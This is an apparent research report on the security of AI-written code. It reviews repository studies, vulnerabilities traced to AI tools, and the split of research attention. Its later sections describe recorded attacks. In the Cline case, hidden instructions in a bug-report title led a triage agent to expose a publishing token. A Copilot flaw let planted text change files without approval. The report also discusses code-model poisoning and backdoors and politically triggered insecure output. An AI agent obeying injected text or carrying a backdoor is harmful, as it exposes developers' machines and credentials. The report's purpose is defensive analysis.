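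Most studies rely on explicit marks to identify AI-written code. A programmer may note in a comment that ChatGPT wrote a function. Many coding tools add their name, usually as a co-author, to a *commit* (a saved set of changes to a project). Some agents also open pull requests from their own accounts.

Much AI-written code has no such mark. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), OpenAI's Codex command-line tool leaves none by default, and researchers cannot see edits that a tool made inside a programmer's editor. Marks can also disappear in a *squash merge*, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one. Counts of marked code therefore give only a minimum for the amount of AI-written code. The marked code may also be unrepresentative, since students and beginners may be more likely than professionals to credit ChatGPT in a comment.

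Marks of AI authorship can also be misleading. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for agents' names among the co-authors of security fixes. They had to discard 29 security advisories because the co-author was a person called Devin, which is also the name of a coding agent.

The alternative is statistical detection, which looks for features that distinguish AI-written from human-written code and needs no marks. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, combined five existing detectors of AI-written text and applied them to the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. On a test set that was half human and half AI-written, the combination had a precision of 71.6 percent and a recall of 72.2 percent. The share of human files that it wrongly labelled as AI-written follows from these two figures:

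```
false alarms = recall × (1 − precision) / precision
             = 0.722 × 0.284 / 0.716
             ≈ 0.29
```

At that rate, a project with no AI-written code would appear to be 29 percent AI-written. In real projects, the team found shares ranging from 25 percent of Java files to 45 percent of TypeScript files. The Java figure is lower than false alarms alone should produce, so the error rate must also vary with the kind of code.

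The human-written half of the test set dates from 2008 to 2010, which guarantees that no language model wrote it. But programming style has changed since then, so the detector may partly be distinguishing old code from new. The team's estimate that AI contributed 60 to 68 percent throughout 2022 makes this more likely, because Copilot mostly completed code as people typed that year and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November.

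The team used the same detector for its security findings, which cover more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. The researchers attribute less than a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI, a share that false alarms alone could explain. They found no significant difference in severity between AI-written and human-written vulnerabilities, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of ten. Attackers could reach 86.8 percent of the AI-written ones over a network, compared with 80.8 percent of the human-written ones. Frequent mislabelling would tend to hide real differences, so the similar severity scores are weak evidence that the two kinds of code are equally dangerous. The paper is also inconsistent about whether AI does more harm than good. In its comparison by language, AI introduces a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixes in every language, but in its timeline for 2022, AI fixes the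 larger share.

### Early counts without a human comparison

For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu, Liang and colleagues searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot". Two researchers read the results and removed files that only mentioned the tool or solved practice exercises. This left 733 Python and JavaScript files, 672 of them credited to Copilot and the rest to similar tools, CodeWhisperer and Codeium. The team ran two static analysis tools on each file and removed false positives by hand.

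The researchers found weaknesses in 29.5 percent of the Python files and 24.2 percent of the JavaScript files. The most common were predictable random numbers, code injection and cross-site scripting. Predictable random numbers are dangerous in a password generator but harmless in most games, and games made up 15.9 percent of the Python files. Most of the projects were small and had few users.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, used the same approach on a larger scale. Their February 2024 searches found 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, over 90 percent of them credited to ChatGPT. They dropped 586 files in which the search phrase was not in a comment, including 280 in which the word "from" was part of an import statement. CodeQL found at least one weakness in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files, or 12.1 percent.

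Some of those weaknesses may be in human-written code. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything after the comment that named the tool as AI-written, and the first weakness typically appeared 43 lines below that comment. They could therefore have attributed the rest of a file to ChatGPT when the comment referred only to one short function.

They also report that Copilot's Python code was safer than ChatGPT's, with 1,739 lines per weakness compared with 399. Dividing the total lines by the total weaknesses in their data gives 163 for Copilot and 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the order. The ranking evidently depends on the averaging method, so it is a poor basis for choosing a tool.

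Neither study can show whether using AI made the code less secure, because neither includes comparable human-written code. The share of files with detected weaknesses also depends on what the programs do, which weaknesses the tool can detect, and the programming language. Among the files credited to ChatGPT, CodeQL found weaknesses in 16.2 percent of the Python files but only 2.5 percent of the TypeScript files.

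Human-written code from the same project, checked with the same tool, is subject to most of these influences. It also reflects the project's habits, which matter because Sun and colleagues found in the laboratory that agents copy flaws from surrounding code. If an agent and the project's human programmers write insecure queries equally often, the project is the more likely cause.

### How long introduced problems last

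In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined what AI-marked commits changed instead of checking whole files. They collected 302,579 commits by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin from 6,299 repositories, each with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). They ran static analysis on every affected file before and after each commit, and counted a problem as introduced only if it was absent before and lay on a line the commit had changed.

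The commits introduced 484,366 problems, of which 89.3 percent were "code smells", such as unused variables, that make code harder to maintain. Another 22,687 were security problems, spread over 5,142 commits, or 1.7 percent of all the commits. In one case, Copilot wrote code for Microsoft's Data Formulator that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into an SQL query, the same mistake as in the joined user lookup. The flaw stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer removed it.

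AI-marked commits introduced about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed, but they introduced and fixed nearly equal numbers of code smells. Commits that add features add code, and new code brings new problems whoever writes it, so the first ratio does not mean that AI is worse than people at security.

The team then checked which problems remained in the latest version of each project. The table groups problems of all types by the age of the commit that introduced them.

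| Time since introduction | Problems tracked | Still present (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3 |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2 |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4 |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8 |
| All | 464,900 | 22.7 |

Nearly four fifths of the newest problems had already disappeared, and the share was only slightly higher among the oldest. Projects may remove most problems quickly and then leave the rest for a long time. However, the age groups come from different periods and projects, so the table does not track one set of problems over time.

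Deleting or rewriting a file can also remove a problem that nobody had noticed. Because most of the problems counted are code smells, security problems may last longer or shorter than the table suggests. In a hand-checked sample of 99 problems, about 86 percent were real, and the automatic judgement of whether they had survived was right about 85 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues chose not to compare the AI-written code with human code because they doubted they could assemble a group of purely human commits. A commit without a mark of AI use may still contain AI-written code.

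### Agents and people in the same projects

Pull requests from agents' own accounts are easier to attribute, and the public dataset AIDev collects them. Two studies used the same 33,596 of these pull requests, all in repositories with more than 100 stars, but measured security differently.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, selected 675 AI-generated pull requests that dealt with security by searching for security terms and having a Gemini model discard irrelevant matches. They ran the static analysis tool Semgrep on each project before and after the change, and found that 104 of the pull requests (15.4 percent) added at least one possible weakness. Inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can use to slow a program to a halt, accounted for 36 percent of the 853 findings. Almost all of these came from rejected Copilot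 pull requests, and one pull request had 109 findings.

The warnings made little difference to whether projects accepted a change. Of the 104 pull requests with warnings, projects merged 51 and rejected 29, and 24 were still open. Warnings appeared in 14 percent of all merged pull requests and 13 percent of all rejected ones. Projects often rejected changes for other reasons, such as inactivity or missing tests. Some reviewers may have judged the warnings harmless, but an agent's attempt to improve security can evidently add a new weakness and still pass review.

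Kraishan instead compared agents with people. The human group consisted of 4,027 pull requests made between December 2024 and July 2025 in 810 repositories that had also received agent pull requests. A program searched the lines added in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript for text patterns that suggest one of eight weaknesses, such as a password written into the code or a query built by joining strings.

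At least one pattern appeared in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the human ones. The difference is statistically significant, although the human figure represents only about 56 pull requests. Agents wrote passwords and other credentials into the code less often (0.9 percent compared with 2.2 percent), and none of the eight weaknesses was significantly more common in their work.

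The agents differed more from one another than from people as a group. The table shows the share of pull requests with a suspicious pattern, and the share of merged ones that projects reverted, or undid, within 90 days.

| Author | Suspicious pattern (percent) | Reverted (percent) | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.6 | 11.5 | 52 |
| OpenAI Codex | 2.5 | 6.1 | 63 |
| Cursor | 1.6 | 11.4 | 96 |
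| Claude Code | 9.5 | 10.5 | 495 |

Devin's changes had the highest revert rate, 14.5 percent. Claude Code's high rate of suspicious patterns was partly due to its larger pull requests, since longer changes have more places for a pattern to occur. Its rate per line was only slightly above the human rate.

This is the best comparison with human work among these studies, but the matching is incomplete. Only 9,750 of the agent pull requests came from the 810 shared repositories, while the revert figures include 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone. The study therefore compared many agent changes with human work in other projects. People may also give agents simpler and better-defined tasks than they take on themselves. Some of the "human" pull requests probably contain AI-written code, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

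Matching text patterns is also a crude way to measure vulnerabilities. An early version of the path traversal pattern matched ordinary import lines and inflated the count for that weakness about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. Text patterns can't detect a missing permission check, because there is no text to match. The results are reassuring about a few recognisable mistakes by the agents of early 2025, but provide little evidence about security in general.

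### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

A published vulnerability is stronger evidence of a real flaw than a static analysis warning, and researchers can sometimes trace the vulnerability back to the code that caused it. *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker from Georgia Tech's SSLab, does this tracing for vulnerabilities in AI-written code. A researcher on the project said in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that nobody had been tracking these vulnerabilities before.

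The Vibe Security Radar team describes a process that begins with a public security advisory and the commit that fixed the flaw. A program uses Git's "blame" function to find the earlier commits that wrote the faulty lines, then checks those commits for the marks of 40 AI coding tools. If a commit has such a mark, a language model examines the fix and judges whether that commit introduced the flaw or only touched the same file.

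Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the tracker linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them rated critical or high severity. Only 24 percent of the 46,831 advisories it scanned had a fix that the method could use. Tracing is also uncertain when a fix only adds a missing check, because there is no faulty line to trace.

Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives less than 0.2 percent, but this is not AI's share of vulnerabilities, because the tracker can miss AI-written code. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, called the count a lower bound in The Register's article *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. Much of its code appears to be AI-written, but most signs of AI use are gone, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI wrote the faulty code in even half of the others, this project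 alone would add more cases than the tracker had found in total.

The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. This could happen without AI-written code becoming any less secure:

- There was more of it. Nearly half of the AI-marked commits that Liu and colleagues tracked were less than three months old.
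- People were finding and reporting more vulnerabilities of every kind. GitHub had published 10,492 reviewed advisories in 2026 by 23 September, as Segal and colleagues found, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each of the three previous years.
- Attribution may have improved, as more tools signed their commits and the tracker learned to recognise them.

To show that AI-written code is becoming less secure, researchers would have to divide the number of vulnerabilities found by the amount of AI-written code in use, and account for how thoroughly people had searched it. Nobody can reliably measure how much AI-written code is in use while so much of it is unlabeled.

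AI tools also help to repair vulnerabilities. Segal and colleagues searched for signs of coding agents in the commits cited by GitHub's 35,774 reviewed advisories, which are usually the fixes. They found signs for 469 advisories. In 448, the commit directly credited an agent or AI assistance. In the other 21, the commit only added a file of instructions or settings for an agent, which does not show that the agent wrote the fix.

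The share of advisories with such signs rose from 0.05 percent in 2024 to 1.0 percent in 2025 and 4.1 percent in 2026. From July to September 2026, the monthly share was between 6.4 and 9.9 percent. The general increase in advisories cannot explain this growth, because the figures are shares of the total. Better marking could explain part of it.

The vulnerabilities in this group were about as severe as others published in the same months, with 53.1 percent high or critical compared with 50.3 percent of the others. Server-side request forgery was about twice as common as in other advisories, and cross-site scripting was half as common. Request forgery may have been more common because the projects that adopted agents early make many network requests. The data do not show who introduced the flaws, so they are not evidence that agents tend to introduce request forgery.

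The 469 advisories and the tracker's 78 vulnerabilities are not comparable enough to show that AI fixes six times as many flaws as it causes. The fixes cover an extra six months, during which the use of agents spread rapidly. Fixes are also easier to attribute to AI, because the advisory usually identifies the commit, whereas the origin of a flaw has to be traced back through the project's history, and the mark of AI authorship may not have survived.

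### Why repository rates are lower than benchmark rates

Repository studies mostly report much lower rates of insecure code than benchmarks do. As of July 2026, models failed Veracode's security test 44 percent of the time, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*. The repository figures range from 1.7 percent to nearly 30 percent, depending partly on what the researchers counted:

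| Study | Unit | Method of checking | With at least one finding (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, Python | File | CodeQL and Bandit, then by hand | 29.5 |
| Schreiber and Tippe | File | CodeQL | 12.1 |
| Rabbi and colleagues | Security-related pull request | Semgrep | 15.4 |
| Kraishan, agents | Pull request | Eight groups of text patterns | 2.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Commit | Semgrep | 1.7 |

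The main reason for the gap is that benchmarks consist of tasks that invite a particular mistake, whereas most changes to a real project adjust a layout, rename a variable or add a test, and offer no opportunity for SQL injection. Roughly,

```
rate in repositories = share of changes where the mistake is possible
                       × failure rate on those changes
```

Suppose the mistake is possible in 5 percent of changes and the model makes it in 44 percent of those. The rate over all changes is then 2.2 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a model can have a low rate in repositories and a high failure rate on a benchmark. The same reasoning explains why Rabbi and colleagues found a fairly high rate, since changes that deal with security offer more chances to make a mistake. Their broader set of checks probably raised the rate too.

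Programmers also reject or correct some insecure suggestions before saving a change, whereas a benchmark scores whatever the model wrote.

Some of the gap comes from flaws, such as missing permission checks, that an attack on the running program can reveal but the repository studies usually miss. Three of the ten most recent vulnerabilities on Vibe Security Radar's list in March 2026 were failures to restrict access. One of them, in code attributed to Claude Code, let anyone become an administrator of a program called MyTube without logging in.

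## Recorded attacks on AI coding tools

Most vulnerabilities that researchers trace to AI tools look like ordinary mistakes. Data poisoning could in principle have caused some of them, but a limited web search in early December 2026 found no confirmed case of poisoned training data making a released code model write vulnerable code. In the recorded attacks, outsiders instead published tampered versions of coding tools and used prompt injection against the agents inside them.

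### Looking for a poisoned code model

The best-known cases of data poisoning involve systems other than code models. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, discusses four in a July memo: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016; manipulations of Wikipedia and of the image dataset LAION; the Russian-linked Pravda Network, which places content where AI developers may collect it; and the poisoning of a clinical model concerned with the blood thinner warfarin.

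Poison Fountain, a campaign that began attracting press coverage in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data. According to SC Media, the data include code with subtle logic errors. The organisers want to make language models worse in general, rather than plant a weakness to exploit later. It is not known whether any developer has trained a model on the data.

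The lack of a confirmed case would be reassuring if a real one were likely to come to light. How much it should reassure depends on that likelihood, *d*:

```
odds of a real case, after finding none  =  odds before × (1 − d)
```

Suppose someone thought there was a 20 percent chance that a poisoned code model was in use. Finding nothing would lower that estimate to about 2 percent if *d* were 0.9, but only to about 18 percent if *d* were 0.1.

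Nobody has measured *d*, but it is probably low. A company that found the joined user lookup in its code would replace it without investigating further, since models also write such queries when no attacker is involved. To confirm poisoning, someone would have to notice that the model writes the payload more often under a particular condition, and then find the responsible examples in the training data, which few model developers disclose. If the trigger occurs only in one company's projects, nobody else would see the pattern.

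### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes the closest thing to a symptom of data poisoning in a widely used model. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote vulnerable code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

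The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the model's instructions, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, which gave 30,250 answers per model. A second language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Checked against a person's independent scores for 85 of the answers, the second model was right about which code was vulnerable 91 percent of the time.

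Without any added phrase, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, although the increase calculated from the rounded figures is 43 percent.

Mentioning Tibet may account for only part of that increase. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* summarises earlier CrowdStrike results, which the Washington Post published in September 2025. In those results, requests for industrial control systems with no political detail produced flawed code 22.8 percent of the time. If that figure comes from the same experiment, mentioning Tibet added 4.4 percentage points. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so the difference would be between 57 and 68 vulnerable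 answers, which could easily be chance. In the September results, the rate rose much more, to 42.1 percent, when the control system was for the Islamic State. But DeepSeek refused 61 percent of requests on that group's behalf, so that rate may be based on far fewer programs.

CrowdStrike reported statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the spiritual movement Falun Gong. It did not publish the statistical tests or say whether it had corrected for the number of phrases it tried. With 120 comparisons against the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

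CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it thinks the model was probably not deliberately trained to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow them may have led it to associate certain groups with negative things, and so to behave badly when a prompt mentions those groups. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, with training on political subjects making the model's code worse. Betley and colleagues found the effect in the other direction, from training on insecure code to worse answers on other subjects.

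Some evidence fits this idea. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model's own training. But this does not show that the same training caused the insecure code.

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts gave the Post further explanations, which Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reproduces. DeepSeek might be sabotaging the code on government instructions. Or the public code associated with places such as Tibet might be of lower quality, or even include files that someone had tampered with. Only such tampering would be data poisoning by an outsider, and nobody has presented any such files as evidence.

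Even a reliable effect would not show that anyone had planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike saw a moderate rise in many kinds of flaws, and the phrases did not trigger any single payload. By contrast, the strongest backdoor in experiments by Tran and colleagues raised the rate of one chosen weakness from about 3 to 95 percent. Weaker backdoors exist, however, so a moderate rise does not rule one out. To settle the question, researchers would need DeepSeek's training data or a record of how the company trained the model.

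*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes several attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding, all of which failed. In one experiment, however, the automatic judge rated 85 percent of the model's code as vulnerable before any sensitive phrase was added, which left little room for an increase. The replicators also had no background in security and had to guess at details that CrowdStrike left out. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the effect, but it shows that people outside the company cannot easily check the finding.

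### Tampered tools and injected instructions

Attacks on the tools themselves are much better documented. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a notice from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traces the attack to an access token with excessive permissions. The attacker used the token to change the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0.

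The malicious code reached users but could not run because of a syntax error. AWS found no changes to its services or its customers' systems. It revoked the token, withdrew the release and published a clean version, 1.85.0. The attacker had got through every control between the source code and users' machines, so the syntax error did more to prevent damage than Amazon's defences did.

A similar attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, did take effect. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of its command-line tool, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Anyone who installed it also got the AI agent OpenClaw. Cline's maintainers published a corrected version about eight hours later, then withdrew the unauthorised one and revoked the token. According to their advisory, in OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), OpenClaw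 is a legitimate program and the attacker changed nothing else in Cline.

The release was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Fewer machines may have been affected than the title implies, because automated systems also download packages.

The Cline attack began with prompt injection. The project used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, and the attacker hid instructions in the title of one. The agent followed them, which gave the attacker a way to get the publishing token. The attack led to software running on other people's computers, although no user had opened a suspicious file. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, writes that a researcher had privately reported the flaw and that Cline did not deal with it promptly.

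Researchers have also found prompt injection flaws before any known attacker used them. One flaw, in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, became public in August 2025 as CVE-2025-53773. According to *CVE-2025-53773*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, instructions hidden in a project could lead Copilot to change files without the user's approval, and an attacker could then run commands on the user's computer. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 7.8 out of ten and released a fix. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reports that Microsoft had seen no exploitation of the flaw and considered exploitation less likely than for other flaws.

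Two months later, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged prompt injection problems in two of Amazon's own coding tools. The user had to have a chat open and direct the agent to a malicious file, after which the agent could run certain commands without asking for approval. Requiring approval does not always help, because developers who approve hundreds of requests are likely to approve a harmful one too. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw through which commands in a malicious project could run automatically once the user had agreed to trust the project. Amazon corrected the flaw in a later version.

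In September 2026 the company AIR Security disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four of the main coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the agents did not properly verify that a plugin was the version someone had reviewed. An attacker could therefore run code on a developer's machine without the developer clicking on anything. The flaw is an ordinary failure to check software before running it, not prompt injection. It was more serious because the agents have the same access to files and credentials as their users.

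All these attacks targeted the developer's computer or credentials. None of the attackers is known to have used an agent to insert a subtle weakness into a customer's program, though someone who can run commands on a developer's machine can also change the code there.

### Package names that models invent

Most programs use *packages*, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Code models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can find out which nonexistent names models often produce and publish malicious packages under them. A programmer who then installs one of these packages on a model's recommendation gets the attacker's code. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

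Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Some of the requests were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of real packages. The share of recommended packages that did not exist averaged at least 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

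The rate for commercial models has changed little since then. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek V3.2's rate of 4.8 percent was higher than that of three of the four closed models but within their range. Smaller open models may invent names more often, but Churilov did not test any.

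These rates are about a fifth lower than in earlier versions of the same study, largely because Churilov had counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have a different name in code than in the registry. PyYAML, for example, appears in code as `yaml`. The earlier versions also compared names with an old list of packages, while the final one checked the live registries.

An attacker needs package names that models invent repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 percent of invented names came from only one model, but Churilov identified 104 that all five models tested had invented. These 104 made up less than 5 percent of the 2,282 invented names but 42 percent of all mentions of invented names. Registry rules prevent attackers from registering some of them. PyPI's security team reported that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the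 list.

So far, few people seem to have taken advantage of this. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1 percent) had been registered. One of those packages is known to have carried malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, which may not be malicious, since defenders also register such names to keep attackers from using them. The list of 104 names was accidentally public for most of that time, but only one was registered. The groups were too small to show an effect of publication unless it was large.

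*Names Can Hurt* (2026) found a higher figure when it tested small models that run on a programmer's own computer. Half of the wrong package names they produced already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. The two results are compatible because Churilov excluded any name that already had a package when the model mentioned it. Many of the prompts for the small models were also designed to invite mistakes.

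Checking that a package exists before installing it helps only until an attacker registers the name. If a package does not exist, the installation fails and a coding agent can try another, but a malicious package installs without an error. Removing a malicious package from a registry does not stop models from suggesting its name. The models Churilov tested still suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had once found malware.

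### How these routes compare with poisoning training data

Preparing poisoned files may take little effort. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, and Fortune (2025) then reported that such attacks could become much more common than people had expected. But an attacker also has to get the files into a developer's corpus and then wait for a model to be trained on it, a delay that the other attack routes avoid.

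| Route | What the attacker needs | When it can take effect | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Files that a developer collects and does not filter out | After the developer trains and releases a model | Insecure code that resembles an ordinary mistake |
| Prompt injection | Text in a place where an agent will read it | When the agent reads it | The text, and any record of the agent's commands |
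| Tampered release | Access to the tool's source code or publishing account | When users install or update the tool | A release that differs from the previous one |
| Invented package name | About $1,160 for querying models, by Churilov's estimate, and a free registration | When someone follows a model's suggestion | A package in a public registry |

An attacker can also test a prompt injection on their own copy of the tool and revise it within minutes. A data poisoner cannot test an attack on a large developer's training run beforehand, and may learn only after the model's release that a filter removed the poisoned files or that later training weakened the backdoor. Poisoning is therefore a poor way to get quick access to programmers' computers, which may be part of the reason no case is known.

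A backdoor in a model could last longer than the attacks on Cline and Amazon. Cline's maintainers ended their incident within a day by replacing one package, and Amazon could withdraw a single release. A developer who discovered a backdoor in a model would have to retrain it or stop offering it, and customers would still have to find the insecure code it had already written for them. Such a backdoor would suit an attacker who wanted long-term access to one company's software and was willing to wait. This kind of attack is also the least likely to appear in a CVE record or a maker's notice.

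## Why less research goes to securing coding tools than to using them for security

Researchers also use code models to make software safer, and this work seems to attract more attention than the security of the models themselves. Research on language models, code and security falls into three lines:

- *Flaw-finding* uses a model to detect vulnerabilities in existing software, and often to repair them.
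- *Secure code generation* measures and reduces the weaknesses in code that models write. BaxBench and SusVibes belong here.
- *Tool protection* deals with attacks on the model or the agent, such as data poisoning and prompt injection.

Several researchers have said that finding flaws gets a disproportionate share of research attention. Wu, Ge and colleagues, who built the Last Secure Code Benchmark, wrote in October 2026 that attention had shifted to offence. They cited CyberGym and ExploitGym, which test whether an agent can reproduce a known vulnerability or write an exploit. Defenders need these skills as much as attackers do. In March 2026 Yan and colleagues called defences against poisoned code models "underexplored". Both teams were introducing their own work to address the shortage, so they had a reason to stress it. Literature reviews are a better test of the claim because they collect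 papers by stated rules.

### Counting the papers

The most useful review is one that covers all three lines of research, as Basic and Giaretta (2024) do in *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*. For the latest version, they searched five databases in January 2026 and kept 102 peer-reviewed studies from 6,072 unique records. The table shows how many studies dealt with each subject and which groups of search terms a paper had to match.

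| Subject | Studies | Search terms required |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting vulnerabilities with a model | 57 | Language models; detection or repair; prompting |
| Vulnerabilities in code that models write | 21 | Language models; security; code generation |
| Poisoned training data | 4 | Language models; security; code generation; poisoning; detection or repair |

The remaining studies, at least 20, dealt with repairing vulnerabilities, which also involves finding flaws. Detection alone had 2.7 times as many studies as insecure generated code and 14 times as many as poisoning.

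The figure for poisoning is probably too low. The search for poisoning studies required papers to match five groups of terms, while each of the other searches required only three. Basic and Giaretta also excluded studies of small models such as CodeBERT, which many poisoning experiments use. Perhaps for this reason, they do not discuss the experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues with the other poisoning studies, though they cite it in their introduction. They do not mention the experiment by Rubel and colleagues. But even if there were three times as many poisoning studies, there would still be almost five times as many on detection.

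Earlier reviews also focus more on using language models for security than on securing coding tools. Basic and Giaretta compare their work with seven other reviews on language models and code security. Five cover detection, one covers vulnerabilities in generated code and one covers poisoning.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) includes 227 studies, 106 of them from 2024. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, found 68 papers on attacks against code models and defences against them. These counts can't be used to calculate the ratio of research on finding flaws to research on protecting the tools, because the two reviews covered different periods and had different rules for what to include. The error could be large, since even among reviews of detection, one includes 227 studies and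 another includes 57.

The review by Chen and colleagues is more informative about protecting the tools themselves. The subject is young, with one paper in 2018, one in 2019 and at least ten in each full year from 2021. Of the review's 68 papers, 56 describe attacks. Only 16 of those (about 29 percent) are about backdoors, and 13 of the 16 involve data poisoning. The other 40 are about *adversarial attacks*, which change the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong answer. For example, an attacker might rename the variables in a vulnerable program so that a model checking it overlooks the flaw.

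Another review, by Wu, Li and colleagues, divides its 149 papers into code generation, detection and translation between programming languages. The proportions partly reflect the reviewers' choices, because they selected representative papers instead of collecting all of them. They also cite an earlier review in which about 71 percent of studies on language models in software engineering were about generation. Many researchers study how models write code, but few of them examine the security of that code.

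*LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) covers 21 studies from 2024 to June 2026 that use language models for security at some stage of software development. The four studies of the coding stage are all about repairing vulnerabilities or analysing patches. One other study is about finding vulnerabilities in agents themselves. The paper's listed search phrases include "LLM vulnerability detection" and "LLM vulnerability repair" but nothing about insecure generated code or poisoning, so the search may have missed work on secure code generation.

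In research on language models in general, more papers once studied the models' vulnerabilities than used the models for security. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) collected 281 papers, most of them from 2023. Of these, 83 used language models to improve security or privacy, 54 used them for attacks, and 144 were about vulnerabilities in the models. (Yao and colleagues also write that most of the papers are about beneficial uses, which contradicts their own figures.) Researchers were evidently willing to study attacks on language models, so the opposite imbalance seems to be particular to code.

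### Research on coding agents since 2025

Basic and Giaretta excluded studies centred on agents, so their count misses the research on protecting tools that has grown most visibly. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (January 2026) draws on 78 recent studies. By September, researchers were examining the files that configure an agent as well as the text it reads. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) checks such files for dangerous settings and cites two large studies of vulnerable or malicious "skills", which are sets of instructions that users add to an agent.

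The gap has probably narrowed for prompt injection, though research on using models to find flaws has grown too, and none of these reviews counts both kinds of study by the same rules. The figure of 78 studies does not measure research on poisoning. A few teams published new poisoning experiments in 2026, but no comparable count exists.

Much of the new work also describes attacks without offering protection. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers 85 articles from 2023 to 2025 on agents of all kinds, with 3.9 attack papers for every defence paper. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), which covers 116 papers, finds that defences concentrate on the attacks researchers have studied most. Existing defences are often weak. According to the January review of prompt injection,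 attackers can get past more than 90 percent of published defences by adapting to them.

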